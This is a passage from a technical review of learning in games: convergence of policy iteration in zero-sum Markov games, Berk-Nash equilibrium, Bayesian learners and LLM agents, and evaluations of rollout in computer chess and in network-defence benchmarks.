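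| Assumed value $v$ | AX | AY | BX | BY | One-shot equilibrium | Value if both repeat it forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | BY | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | AX | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | AY | 8 |

The equilibrium value is 8, but a run that starts from 12 alternates between 12 and 4 forever. When the game seems to be worth 12, the opponent chooses Y to try to end it, and the player switches to B to keep it going. Together these choices repeat the smallest payment, which brings the value down to 4. At that value, the player no longer minds if the game ends, so the player switches back to A and the opponent returns to X, which brings the value back to 12. The method goes straight to the equilibrium from any value strictly between 6 and 10, and cycles from any value below 6 or above 10.

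*Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) reports that the method is very effective in practice when it converges, but unreliable because it is hard to tell whether it will. Hoffman and Karp's 1966 method always converges, but every round includes solving a complete one-player problem because it evaluates one side's strategy against the opponent's best response.

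Winnicki and Srikant, in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, restore convergence by looking further ahead. They apply value iteration $\ell-1$ times before solving the one-shot games, and then evaluate the new pair of strategies over $m$ steps. The method converges to the equilibrium value if

$$\gamma^{\ell-1} + \frac{2(1+\gamma^m)\gamma^{\ell-1}}{1-\gamma} < 1.$$

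The usual proof of policy improvement does not cover steps that optimise for both sides, but a contraction argument does. Suppose the lookahead has brought the estimate within $e$ of the equilibrium value. One more value iteration brings it within $\gamma e$, so it changes the estimate by at most $(1+\gamma)e$. Evaluating the new pair of strategies over $m$ steps can enlarge that change by a factor of at most $(1+\gamma^m)/(1-\gamma)$. The result is therefore within

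$$\left[1 + \frac{(1+\gamma^m)(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\right]e$$

of the equilibrium. Since $e$ is at most $\gamma^{\ell-1}$ times the error at the start of the round, a large enough $\ell$ makes every round reduce the error.

With full evaluation ($m \to \infty$), the condition requires a depth of 9 for $\gamma = 0.75$, 30 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 529 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The example above needs a depth of only 3. Two value iterations change the estimate from 12 to 10 and then 8.5, or from 4 to 6 and then 7.5, and solving the one-shot game with either final estimate gives AY. At a depth of 2, the estimates are exactly 10 and 6. The one-shot games then have tied solutions, and an unlucky choice among them keeps the cycle going.

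According to Winnicki and Srikant, a larger $m$ can reduce the depth required. This seems to be an artefact of the bound. With $m = 1$ the method is plain value iteration, which converges at any depth, yet for $\gamma = 0.9$ the condition demands 36. If we add up the changes over the $m$ evaluation steps more carefully, the error shrinks in each round by at least the factor

$$\gamma^{\ell}\left[1 + \frac{(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma^{m-1})}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

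which is $\gamma^\ell$ for $m=1$ and grows with $m$. Long evaluation of a pair of strategies that neither side will keep is what causes the cycling, and depth compensates for it.

This kind of lookahead optimises for both sides at once. Looking further ahead against a fixed conjecture does not have the same effect. A guard who conjectures that the intruder will always go right protects the right door however far ahead the guard looks, so the cycle of four continues.

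*Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) offers an alternative to deep lookahead. It keeps the depth at one and adds a penalty to each one-shot game that discourages both sides from straying far from a default strategy, such as choosing at random. With the penalty, a small change in the values can no longer flip the solution from one action to another. Each round is then a step of Newton's method on a smooth equation, and if the penalty has strength $\tau$, the error after the step is at most proportional to the square of the old error divided by $\tau$. The method starts with a strong penalty and weakens it gradually to keep the error small enough for the next step to work. Li proves that both strategies converge to an equilibrium at a geometric rate, but the guaranteed rate is slow. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and two actions per side, halving the error bound takes about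 1,250 rounds, compared with seven for value iteration.

These methods require computing both strategies together. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies two separate learners that each see the state and their own actions and payoffs, but never the opponent's actions. The first goal is for their current strategies to approach an equilibrium, which is stronger than the convergence of average strategies in fictitious play. The second is for a learner to approach a best response if the opponent's strategy converges, so that it exploits a weak opponent's mistakes.

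### Berk-Nash equilibrium

If learning with a limited set of candidate conjectures comes to rest, it need not do so at a Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo proposed a different concept for this case, which appeared in its final form in 2016. A pair of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each player has a probability distribution over its candidates that meets two conditions:

- **Optimality:** the player's strategy is a best response to what this distribution predicts.
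- **Consistency:** the distribution gives positive probability only to candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from what the player observes when both sides play these strategies.

The first part of the name refers to Robert Berk, who in 1966 studied where Bayesian learning ends up when every model under consideration is wrong.

| Equilibrium | The player's strategy | The player's conjecture |
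|---|---|---|
| Nash | best response to the opponent's real strategy | correct |
| Self-confirming | best response to the conjecture | correct about everything the player observes, possibly wrong about the rest |
| Berk-Nash | best response to the conjecture | the closest available candidate, possibly wrong even about what the player observes |

Fudenberg and Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. An example with a single decision-maker is the advertiser whose beliefs are wrong but correctly predict sales at the chosen budget.

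In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a player may hold a conjecture forever even though the evidence contradicts it. Suppose the guard considers only two possibilities, that the intruder goes left with probability 0.1 or 0.6. The intruder considers only one, that the guard chooses at random. It therefore thinks both doors are equally good, and happens to go left 45% of the time. The divergence from this rate is 0.05 for the candidate 0.6 and 0.41 for the candidate 0.1, so the guard settles on 0.6 and always protects the left door. Both players now respond optimally to their closest candidate, and more data will not change what either believes. The guard's cost is 5.5, but it would be 5 if the guard chose at random and 4.5 if it always protected the right door. The intruder also does badly, since it would never be caught if it always went right.

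If one of a player's candidate conjectures predicts the player's observations exactly, the smallest divergence is zero and the player's conjecture must be right about everything the player sees. When this is true for both players, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If each player's observations also determine how the opponent would respond to every alternative, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

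### What conjectural online learning proves

The consistency theorem shows that the posterior concentrates on the closest candidates. Li and colleagues also show in a corollary that if the players' empirical strategies converge, their limit is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In their abstract, they state that the strategies do converge, but the corollary assumes this and its proof does not establish it. Empirical strategies are averages over past play, so even when they converge, the actions may keep changing, as in fictitious play. Li and colleagues leave the convergence of the current strategies to future work.

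The corollary also covers a much simpler game than network defence, in which chance draws a new state each round, independently of earlier actions, and both sides see each other's actions afterwards. The players are myopic, meaning that they minimise only the current round's cost. Rollout then reduces to a best response to the sampled conjecture, without simulating future rounds. In the network game, by contrast, the defender restores a server so that it will still be healthy later.

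Hammar and colleagues state a similar corollary for their network game, again provided that play converges. They also weaken the definition, requiring a player's strategy to be optimal only given its lookahead horizon and fixed base strategy. In the server game, a defender with one-step lookahead and a base strategy of never restoring can therefore meet this definition while restoring a healthy server at every step, even though that is not a best response to any attack rate.

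### When Bayesian learners reach a Nash equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem about prediction leads to a stronger result for players who consider more possibilities. Each player has beliefs about the opponent's complete strategy for a repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. If the beliefs rule out nothing that can happen, a condition called a "grain of truth", the players' behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

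Prediction can succeed even when the opponent is also learning. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, explains that a learning opponent still follows a fixed strategy, in the sense that its starting beliefs, how it updates them and how it chooses actions together determine what it will do after every possible history. The player has to learn this one rule, which stays the same even as the opponent's actions change.

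The grain of truth may be impossible to satisfy. In the guard game, two players who each predict the other's next door with certainty and respond to the prediction cannot both be right, because the guard would then have picked the same door as the intruder and the intruder a different door from the guard. Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the conflict is much more general. Beliefs broad enough to contain the opponent's real strategy are often incompatible with best responses after every possible history. Norman found in 2022 that, except in one class of games, it is enough to predict and respond well along the path that play takes.

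A game belongs to this class if openly committing to any single action, when the opponent responds optimally, gives each player less than the lowest payoff the opponent could hold that player to in ordinary play. In the guard game, where the guard receives 1 when the doors match, the guard gets 0 from its best commitment, and the intruder can hold it to no less than 0.5 in ordinary play. The intruder's values are the same. The class includes every zero-sum game in which both sides have to randomise. This is a serious restriction for security applications, where players often need to be unpredictable.

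Kang's theorem excludes the same class. It concerns agents built on language models, which the paper treats as sampling from their beliefs rather than exactly maximising expected payoff. At each decision, the agent draws one complete opponent strategy from its posterior and plays a best response to it. In the experiments, the language model selects one opponent strategy from a short list. A program then rolls out each of the agent's candidate strategies against it and picks the one with the highest value. Conjectural online learning samples its conjecture in the same way.

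Kang bounds the loss from responding to a single draw from the posterior. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the candidates have posterior probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the agent's expected payoff under its own beliefs is at most $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ below the best possible. This bound is the probability that two independent draws differ. It is 0.39 for probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and 0.04 for 0.98 and 0.02. The loss vanishes as the posterior concentrates, and also if the remaining candidates all lead to the same payoffs from that point on.

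By the theorem, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game if the opponent's real strategy is on the agent's list and the posterior concentrates in this way. For agents who consider only the next round, Kang proves convergence only to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Sustained cooperation requires an agent that simulates how the opponent will react later. Another version of the theorem covers agents who must learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

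Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games, and reports that the results agreed with the theory. The assumptions were easy to satisfy in these tests because the candidate strategies were few and deterministic, and Kang chose them so that a wrong candidate would eventually predict an action the opponent did not take. An opponent whose strategy was not among the candidates would put the agent back in the situation that Berk-Nash equilibrium describes.

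### Computing a Berk-Nash equilibrium

One can also look for the resting points directly instead of running the learning process until it reaches them. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) does this for a single decision-maker whose models of the environment may all be wrong. The environment reacts to actions but does not learn, so the method does not yet cover two players who adapt to each other.

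Their formulation combines two sets of equations. The first describes how often the decision-maker expects to visit each state and take each action under its model. A linear program over these frequencies finds its best response. The second describes the frequencies that the same strategy produces in the real environment. The list of models is finite, and each model's divergence from reality is a weighted sum of the real frequencies. A solution is a model and a strategy where the strategy is optimal under the model and no other model on the list fits the resulting data better.

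The search is unstable because a tiny change in the model can flip the best response from one action to another. Zhu and Han therefore add a reward for randomness, which makes the best response unique and lets it change smoothly with the model. An outer problem chooses the model that fits best, and an inner problem computes the strategy. They also give an online version that treats each model as an option to try, discards implausible models and searches more finely among the rest.

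Zhu and Han prove that a solution exists if the models form a continuous, convex range and every strategy keeps visiting all states. A finite list of models does not meet the first condition, so a solution may not exist. Suppose there are two models, and the action chosen under each produces results that fit the other better. The decision-maker then keeps cycling, as the guard and the intruder did, even though it has no opponent.

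## Tests in computer chess and network defence

The chess tests measure how well rollout works with a fixed conjecture about a very strong opponent. In the network tests, the defender learns its conjecture during play.

### The chess program and its scores

Gundawar and colleagues built their program in 2024 from unmodified, existing chess engines. For each legal move, one engine predicts the opponent's reply and another evaluates the resulting position. The program then plays the move with the best evaluation. The base strategy is the evaluating engine's own play, and its evaluations serve as the cost estimates.

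The engines were Stockfish and the free version of Komodo Dragon, with 0.5, 2 or 5 seconds for each call. In the tests with an exact conjecture, the opponent played the predicted reply. In the other tests, a separate copy of the predicting engine chose the opponent's moves under the same time limit. The copy sometimes departed from the prediction because these engines do not always choose the same move in the same position. The fortified version of the program keeps the evaluating engine's own move if it has the better evaluation.

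A win counts as 1 point and a draw as 0.5. The first engine in each row evaluates positions for the program, and the second is the opponent.

| Engines | Seconds per call | Approximate | Approximate, fortified | Exact | Exact, fortified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish v Stockfish | 0.5 | 8–2 | 7–3 | 7.5–2.5 | 8–2 |
| | 2 | 5.5–4.5 | 6.5–3.5 | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 |
| | 5 | 10–10 | 10.5–9.5 | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 |
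| Komodo v Komodo | 0.5 | 7–3 | – | 8.5–1.5 | 8–2 |
| | 2 | 6.5–3.5 | – | 6.5–3.5 | 8.5–1.5 |
| | 5 | 6–4 | – | 6.5–3.5 | 7.5–2.5 |
| Stockfish v Komodo | 0.5 | 8–2 | – | 10–0 | 10–0 |
| | 2 | 8–2 | – | 9.5–0.5 | 9–1 |
| | 5 | 9–1 | – | 10–0 | 9–1 |

The program lost none of these games, so its number of wins can be calculated from the scores. Against Stockfish at 0.5 seconds, the standard version won 11 of 20 games and drew the rest. If the two sides were equally strong, the chance of it winning all 11 decisive games would be 1 in 2,048. Twenty games is a small sample, but the advantage at this speed is unlikely to be luck. At 5 seconds, the standard version drew all 30 games. Any advantage there must be small, since a program that won 10% of its games would have only a 4% chance of drawing all 30.

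Stockfish is stronger than Komodo even without rollout, so the matches between them are little help in measuring how much rollout adds. They do show the benefit of an exact conjecture. The standard version won 29 of 30 games with exact predictions of the opponent's replies and 20 of 30 with approximate ones. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. Gundawar and colleagues describe the difference between exact and approximate prediction as relatively small, which fits Stockfish's matches against itself but not the ones against Komodo.

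Even the approximate conjecture was a good one, since the predicting engine was the same program as the opponent and had the same time limit. No published score comes from a match where the predictor was weaker than the opponent or played in a different style. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how much a seriously wrong conjecture would worsen the results.

The evidence for fortification is weak. At 0.5 seconds against Stockfish, it raised one score by half a point and lowered the other by a full point. At 2 and 5 seconds, the fortified version won 6 of 50 games against Stockfish and the standard version won 1 of 50. If fortification made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time.

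### Unequal computing time

The program makes about two engine calls for every legal move. In a position with 30 legal moves, it makes about 60 calls, which take 30 seconds of engine time at 0.5 seconds each. The opponent had only the resources that the program used to evaluate one legal move. The program's calls can run in parallel, so with enough processors, choosing a move takes only about twice as long as a single call. But Stockfish would also play better with sixty times the computation. The study has no match in which both sides used the same total computation, so it cannot show whether rollout uses the extra computation better than a longer engine search would.

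Gundawar and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from considering every legal move at the first step, whereas engines discard some. In their theory, considering every move makes the first step an exact Newton step. They argue that the extra depth cannot explain the improvement, because strong engines already look more than 20 moves ahead.

A simpler version of the program evaluates the position after each legal move from the opponent's side, without predicting a reply, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. At 0.5 seconds it beat Stockfish 6.5–3.5, while the full version won 8–2. At 2 seconds the simpler version drew 5–5. Considering every legal move therefore seems to help even without predicting the reply. But the simpler version also uses far more computation than its opponent, because it makes one engine call per legal move. The difference between 6.5 and 8 points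 in ten games is too small to show that predicting the reply adds anything.

They also tried the simpler version with two neural networks from Google DeepMind that evaluate moves without any search. It beat the network with 136 million parameters 7–3 and the one with 270 million 7.5–2.5, losing one game in each match. Stockfish generated the first 12 moves of each game and took over again from the networks once 12 or fewer pieces remained.

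Looking two moves ahead gave the best results at 0.5 seconds, scoring 6–0 against an exactly predicted Stockfish and 5.5–0.5 against an approximately predicted one. It won 11 of these 12 games, compared with 11 of 20 for one-step lookahead. However, with 30 legal moves at each step, the program needs up to 1,830 calls, or about 15 minutes of engine time, to choose a single move. At 2 seconds, only two games were played with each kind of prediction, and the scores were 1.5–0.5 and 1–1.

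### Chess engines since 2024

Engine developers usually rely on much longer matches. *Chessformer* (2026) compares two neural networks for the engine Leela Chess Zero over 2,000 games and finds a gain of more than 100 Elo rating points. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. The 14 months of development from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 17 added about 46 points, which raises the expected score in a ten-game match only from 5 to 5.7.

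The rollout program's combined score of 15.5–4.5 at 0.5 seconds corresponds to a lead of about 215 Elo points, with a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 370. This is several times larger than a year's progress in engine design, which suggests that much of the lead comes from the additional computation.

The 2024 scores are now dated. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) names Stockfish 18 as the strongest engine, and Leela with the new network has beaten Stockfish in several competitions. In the June 2025 lecture *Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, Bertsekas presented the same Stockfish scores as the 2024 study and no new matches. The scores therefore do not show that the method would improve today's engines.

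### Testing a learned conjecture on a network

Li et al. and Hammar et al. tested conjectural online learning on a network of 64 servers. They ran attacks on a virtual copy of the network and measured the alerts. The larger study used about 100,000 measurements to determine how often each alert level occurs, and most of the tests then simulated the game with alerts drawn from these frequencies. Hammar's thesis explains that the virtual network was used because earlier response systems with guarantees of optimality had been tested only by mathematical analysis or in simulation, which left their practical value unproven.

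In the test by Li and colleagues, the attacker used rollout with a lookahead horizon of one. The defender initially considered horizons of one and two equally likely. Averaged over 20 runs, its posterior converged to the correct horizon after 5 steps. The defender's base strategy was to recover the servers at every step, and the attacker's was to attack with probability 0.05.

Li and colleagues compared the defender's cost under conjectural online learning with its cost under two methods based on PPO, the actor-critic algorithm. The first was the best-response learning whose costs oscillated. In the second, both sides learned continuously during play, and the cost did not converge. The cost was much steadier under conjectural online learning.

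A low cost in this test does not necessarily mean few intrusions. An unnecessary recovery adds 1 to the defender's cost, but recovering a compromised network subtracts 1. If the attacker attacked at every step and the defender could see the state, recovering at every step would add 1 per step, while letting the attacker in and recovering at the next step would subtract 1 every two steps. The defender in the test could not see the state, so waiting for an intrusion was riskier, but the cost function still assigns a lower cost to recovering after an intrusion than to preventing one.

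### Which tests put the truth outside the candidate set

Hammar and colleagues ran five tests, each with a different kind of uncertainty. The first four were simulations, and the fifth ran on the virtual network itself.

| Test | What the defender does not know | Is the truth a candidate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker's horizon (1 or 2) | Yes | Settles after 5 steps |
| 2 | Number of clients (9 or 12) | Yes | Settles after 18 steps if the number stays fixed |
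| 3 | Probability that an attack succeeds | No | Settles on the closest candidate |
| 4 | Attacker's horizon and success probability | Only the horizon | Both settle, the horizon much sooner |
| 5 | How often clients and attacker cause alerts | Yes | Adapts after a change |

In the first two tests, the defender's cost rose as its conjecture moved further from the truth. This agrees with the theory but need not hold in other games, since a wrong conjecture can still lead to the right action. In a version of Test 2 where the number of clients changed at every step, the posterior never settled. This was expected, because the convergence theorem assumes that the game stays the same.

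Only tests 3 and 4 put the truth outside the candidate set. In one run of test 3, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success probabilities from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05. This resembles a wrong conjecture about the opponent, because an attacker who tries at every step and succeeds 80% of the time compromises servers at the same rate as one who tries 80% of the time and always succeeds. The results for these tests show how quickly the posterior settled, but not how much the remaining error harmed the defender.

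No test deliberately placed the attacker's strategy itself outside the candidate set. In the tests of the attacker's horizon, the defender knew that the attacker used rollout, and the candidate set included the true horizon. The tests therefore do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who follows some other plan or deliberately misleads the defender.

In test 5, the defender decided whether to block the internet address behind each alert. Hammar and colleagues compared this defender with Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention system, under two fixed rules, one for high-priority alerts and one for medium-priority alerts. Before step 50, the attacker's traffic caused medium-priority alerts 30% of the time, and client traffic did so 10% of the time. After step 50 these percentages were reversed, so a medium-priority alert became evidence that the traffic came from a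 client, and the medium-priority rule, which had been sensible before, now blocked the wrong traffic.

Conjectural online learning adapted to the change. Together with the high-priority rule it blocked the least client traffic, and together with the medium-priority rule it blocked the most attack traffic. However, the defender had an advantage over Snort because it considered only the two alert patterns that occurred.

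### Convergence times

Hammar and colleagues also measured how long the methods took to converge. The versions of the game differ in their candidate values for unknown quantities, such as the probability that an attack succeeds.

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Conjectural online learning, 2 horizons | 6.7 |
| 3 horizons | 11.4 |
| 4 horizons | 39.1 |
| 8 horizons | 137.3 |
| 2 versions of the game, horizon known | 12.9 |
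| 192 versions of the game, horizon known | 29.9 |
| 4 horizons and 192 versions of the game | 194.6 |
| PPO against a fixed attacker | 9.2 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | about 4,800 |
| Alternating best responses | did not converge |

Neural fictitious self-play, which combines fictitious play with neural networks that learn from simulated games, took almost five times as long as conjectural online learning in its largest setting. But Hammar and colleagues say that a direct comparison is not feasible because the methods have different goals and assume different information and computing power. Conjectural online learning stops at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where each side may still have a wrong conjecture, while neural fictitious self-play and fictitious play are designed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play also assumes a correct model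 and unlimited computation, and PPO and neural fictitious self-play are meant for training before play rather than learning during it.

PPO took 9.2 minutes to learn a response to a fixed attacker, less time than conjectural online learning needed with three or more horizons. This comparison is no fairer than the others, because responding to a fixed attacker is easier.

Adding candidates slows convergence, by an amount that depends on the kind of candidate as well as the number. Going from 2 to 8 horizons multiplied the time by 20, while going from 2 to 192 versions of the game only slightly more than doubled it. This is probably because a longer list of horizons includes more distant ones, and the time to compute the attacker's rollout grows exponentially with its horizon.

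### Rollout with aggregated beliefs

Hammar and Li later worked with a different team, including Bertsekas, on *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025). Their method responds to changes in the network by updating the model and running rollout on it. They assume that the attacker's strategy is fixed and part of the model, so the defender faces a one-player problem with hidden states.

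The method first computes a base strategy for a simplified problem with fewer beliefs. A system of eight servers, each healthy or compromised, has 256 states. The simplified problem keeps only the beliefs that put all the probability on one state or split it evenly between two. This gives 32,896 beliefs, few enough for dynamic programming to solve the problem. During play, the defender estimates its belief from a sample of possible states, updated after each alert. It then improves the base strategy by truncated rollout, using the cost from the simplified problem to estimate the cost after the point where the rollout stops.

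They tested the method on eight virtual servers running on three physical machines, with one decision every 30 seconds. They had estimated the alert frequencies from 24,386 earlier steps. In a second test, new background processes started after step 200 and changed the pattern of alerts.

| Strategy | Computation before play | Computation per decision | Cost, stable system | Cost, changed system |
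|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover every fifth step | none | 0.01 s | 168.1 | 168.1 |
| Base strategy | 17 min | 0.01 s | 106.0 | 114.5 |
| One-step lookahead, no simulation | 17 min | 0.9 s | 34.6 | 38.8 |
| One-step lookahead, 20 simulated steps | 17 min | 7.5 s | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| Two-step lookahead, 20 simulated steps | 17 min | 19.3 s | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| PPO | 80 min | 0.01 s | 19.7 | 49.7 |

Most of the improvement came from a single step of lookahead, which cut the cost from 106.0 to 34.6 in the stable system. Simulating the base strategy for 20 more steps reduced the cost by another third. The policy improvement theorem does not strictly guarantee these gains, because the simulations were short and ended in an estimate.

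In the stable system, PPO did about as well on average as the best version of rollout, but its results varied much more. The standard deviation over five evaluations was 9.3 for PPO and 0.45 for rollout with two-step lookahead. After the change, rollout adapted in 19 seconds, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes of further training on the same hardware. Rollout adapts quickly because it uses the updated model at the next decision and does not need a new base strategy. The 19 seconds do not include the time needed to detect the change and update the model, which must happen first.

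The same study also used CAGE-2, a simulated network defence benchmark on which researchers have tested more than 35 methods. The defender has 145 possible actions, and the game has more than $10^{47}$ states. To make this manageable, the method reduces each state to the attacker's location, its target and the arrangement of decoys, which are fake services meant to attract attackers. This leaves 427,500 combinations.

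In the standard version of CAGE-2, the base strategy had an average cost of 15.19, and one step of lookahead lowered it to 13.32. Longer lookahead and simulation lowered it only to 13.23 at best. This roughly matches the two leading earlier methods, one of which, Cardiff, uses deep reinforcement learning and reached 13.31. PPO did much worse, at 119 or more, so it is a poor guide to what trained strategies can achieve on this benchmark.

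Simulation mattered much more when the decoys stopped working after step 20. One-step lookahead without simulation lowered the cost only from 61.72 to 58.23, but adding 20 simulated steps lowered it to 39.05. Two-step lookahead with the same simulation lowered it to 37.89. C-POMCP, a tree-search method designed for CAGE-2, reached 38.71 with 30 seconds per decision, about twice as long. The terminal estimate came from the simplified problem with working decoys, so it was probably inaccurate once they failed. Longer simulations reduced its influence.

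The attacker's strategy was fixed in all these tests. The study's suggestions for future work include measuring how sensitive the method is to errors in the model and extending it to attackers who adapt to the defence.
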